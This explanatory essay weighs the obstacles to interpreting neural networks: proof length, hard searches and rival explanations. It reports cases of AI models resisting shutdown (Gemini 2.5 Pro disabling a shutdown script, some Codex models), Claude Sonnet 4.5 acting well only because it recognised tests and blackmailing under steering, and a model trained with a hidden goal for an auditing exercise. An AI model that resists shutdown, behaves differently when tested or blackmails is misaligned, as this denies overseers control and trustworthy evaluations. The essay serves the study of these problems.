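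The length of a proof can depend greatly on the kind of reasoning allowed. The puzzle about eleven pigeons and ten holes is hard for most satisfiability solvers because they use a restricted kind of reasoning called resolution. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution proofs for such puzzles grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. A person can prove the result in one line by counting the holes. Understanding a network can similarly shorten a proof about it, as it did for the small transformers that find the largest of four numbers.

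Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that researchers will understand models well enough to give robust guarantees. In an interview quoted in *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, he says this is because models contain many complexities and messy details. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

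In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues that networks have some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. This is an empirical version of irreducible length, because an account of the clear structure alone is incomplete and an account of everything would be very long. The team also mentions self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when an experimenter disables one part, making the results unclear.

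Even a proven guarantee can cover less than people want. The property has to be precise enough to test, and nobody can yet write "never gives harmful advice" as a mathematical condition on outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that people use whole systems, in which a network may call other software or work with other networks. A proof about one network does not cover the rest of the system.

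### Testing for one property

Irreducible length is no obstacle to testing for many properties, because a test needs only a yes-or-no answer and a reason to trust it. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its network uses the entry for an applicant's ethnic group. If every weight leading out of that input is zero, the network doesn't use it, however complicated the rest of the network is, though it may still infer the ethnic group from the postcode.

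How much computation the search takes depends on the property. A program can quickly check which neurons respond to a given set of pictures. Finding a hidden trigger can be like guessing a password, and proving that there isn't one requires a guarantee that covers every possible input.

Researchers can practise on models that have a known secret. Google DeepMind describes a test in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then had other researchers try to discover it. Sparse autoencoders were useful for this. But the researchers also had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions were essentially elaborate text searches. It is unclear whether those solutions would work on a model whose goal arose by accident.

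Detection may not require an explanation. Google DeepMind's team found that classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features mostly did not work better on new kinds of data, though the team had expected interpretability to help. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Non-uniqueness matters only if the explanations disagree about the property in question, as the postcode and ethnic-group explanations of the bank's decisions do. If the network ignores the applicant's age according to both explanations, the bank can answer a question about age without choosing between them.

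### Predicting and steering behaviour

Google DeepMind's main example of steering is Anthropic's audit of its own language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. This happened because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Researchers at Anthropic compared the model's internal values on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, called a steering vector. When they subtracted this vector from the model's internal values, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The method worked even though they understood very little of what the model was doing. The vector may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour itself. Google DeepMind's team thinks this is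 unlikely here but says that researchers should check for it.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the same case to argue that interpretability researchers should work on tasks connected to concrete safety goals. His team no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering, but it doesn't say this is impossible, and it cannot rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment. It also says that its change of direction does not depend on the long tail of messy rules. The team's argument is about what is useful within roughly ten years, so it doesn't require any of the three claims to be true in principle.

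Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves even the weak version of their principle. That would be reasonable for researchers who want to understand most of what a network does, but less compelling for those who want to steer it, since the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in steering the model with a very incomplete understanding of it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also favour steering. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them. They have a stake in this method, since they write that "we" have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. They disagree with the mechanistic programme about how to study networks, but they don't claim that all interpretability is hopeless. Their objection about unusual cases also applies to representation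 engineering, because a pattern that controls behaviour in most situations may fail in rare ones.

Non-uniqueness can make steering take more work. Several steering vectors completely stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from saying that it was being tested, but did not make it more likely to blackmail someone in the test scenario. Other vectors also stopped it from saying this, but did make blackmail more likely. An investigator who checked only whether the model said it was being tested would have considered all of these vectors equally good.

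A prediction can likewise succeed for one model and fail for another. A Google DeepMind team investigated why its model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team told the model that shutting down took priority, it always complied. But when the research group Palisade did follow-up work, some OpenAI Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this clarification.

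### The one true account

If two incompatible explanations meet the same criteria, those criteria cannot show that either one is the true account. Irreducible length does not prevent us from identifying the true account if the account is allowed to be as long as the network. When the search is hard, finding the account takes more computation, but this does not determine whether a true account exists.

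Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject non-uniqueness at this level. They think a network contains a single idealised explanation of itself, and they defend this view by adapting an argument from the philosophy of science. The original argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. For example, navigation satellites would not work if the theory of relativity were far from the truth.

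Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. A network makes accurate predictions about new data, so its internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. If a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the network's internal values at every layer, including under interventions, it probably corresponds to the network's real mechanism.

This is a good reason to take such an explanation seriously, but it does not show that the explanation is unique, because another might also predict every layer well. In the logic-gate experiments, interventions nearly settled which algorithm a network used but left more than one possibility for which neurons carried out a step.

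Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the concepts its readers already have and on what they want to do with it. So even if a network has one real mechanism, there may be many good explanations of it for different readers.

### Is irreducible length the only intrinsic barrier?

Length can seem like the only obstacle that nobody can ever overcome. Finding an explanation takes time, which seems like a practical problem, and a further experiment can often separate rival explanations. But if no short explanation exists, no amount of work will produce one. Length also has the firmest mathematical support, because the counting argument for coin-flip tables needs no unproven assumption, while the hardness theorems matter only if P and NP differ.

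However, irreducible length rules out only goals that require an explanation to be both complete and short. An explanation doesn't need to be short if a computer checks it, and it often doesn't need to be complete if the goal is to detect a property or steer behaviour. Whether length is a barrier also depends on who has to read the explanation.

Search hardness may be just as final for someone who needs a guarantee, because an explanation is of no practical use if no available method can find it in time. No theorem shows that this is true of any particular trained network, so the barrier is possible but unproven. Non-uniqueness is permanent only when the rival explanations agree on every input and intervention, and even then it only prevents us from choosing between them.

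### What would help with each obstacle?

| Remedy | Search hardness | Irreducible length | Non-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | helps with easy networks, but little with the hardest | allows longer machine-checked explanations | allows more experiments |
| AI systems as investigators | provide more labour and perhaps better methods | help if they may read the explanation in place of a person | can design experiments to separate rivals |
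| Different training | can make the mechanism easier to find | can shorten explanations of new networks | can reduce the number of rivals |
| Better criteria | can replace a hard search with an easier one | help only by changing the goal | can rule out rivals |

AI systems already do some of this work. Google DeepMind counts investigations by AI agents among the field's successes. In 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a language model to write candidate rules, a task that would be tedious for a person. The added labour alone did not produce reliable short descriptions of most weights, but a better method might find more.

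NP-hardness limits AI investigators as it limits any other program, but they may still be much better than people at finding methods that work on ordinary trained networks.

AIs can also read far more than people can. A thousand of them could divide a directory of stored facts among themselves, but splitting the work would go much less well for a tangled procedure, because each AI would need to know what the others had found.

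If only an AI system can follow an explanation, people have to decide whether to trust the system's conclusion. They can ask for a proof that a simple program can check if they want a guarantee. The AI system may have to leave things out to give them a readable account, and they would then again have to decide how much error to accept.

Different training can help only with future networks. It can also be expensive, as it was for OpenAI's sparse transformers. In 2025, Google DeepMind saw progress on models designed to be interpretable but no sign that the methods would become cheap enough for the most capable systems. Suzuki and Wang note that this objection does not apply where a simpler model is good enough.

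The easiest change is often to the criteria a circuit must meet. Because many kinds of circuits are hard to find, Adolfi and colleagues ask what each kind is useful for, then look for kinds that are easier to find and still useful. For example, a quasi-minimal circuit is quick to find and still identifies one neuron whose deletion breaks the circuit. A patched circuit identifies neurons that an investigator can use to steer the output.

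However, the circuits that are easier to find offer less control. If someone deletes the neuron that breaks a quasi-minimal circuit, the full network may still produce the same behaviour by another route. To block every route, an investigator needs a necessary circuit, preferably a small one, because deleting many neurons may damage other abilities. But small necessary circuits are hard to find, even approximately.

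Criteria also help when researchers connect them to a goal. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's internal values. The team now considers this a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the results to be useful. It recommends proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for the real aim, such as finding a hidden goal in a model. These tests can also mislead, since a lie detector that responds only to explicit plans to lie could score well and still miss strategic deception.

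Rao recommends judging methods by the accuracy they achieve at a stated level of complexity. This would make explanations easier to compare, but it would not determine how much accuracy is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a guarantee for a safety-critical system may require a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering.
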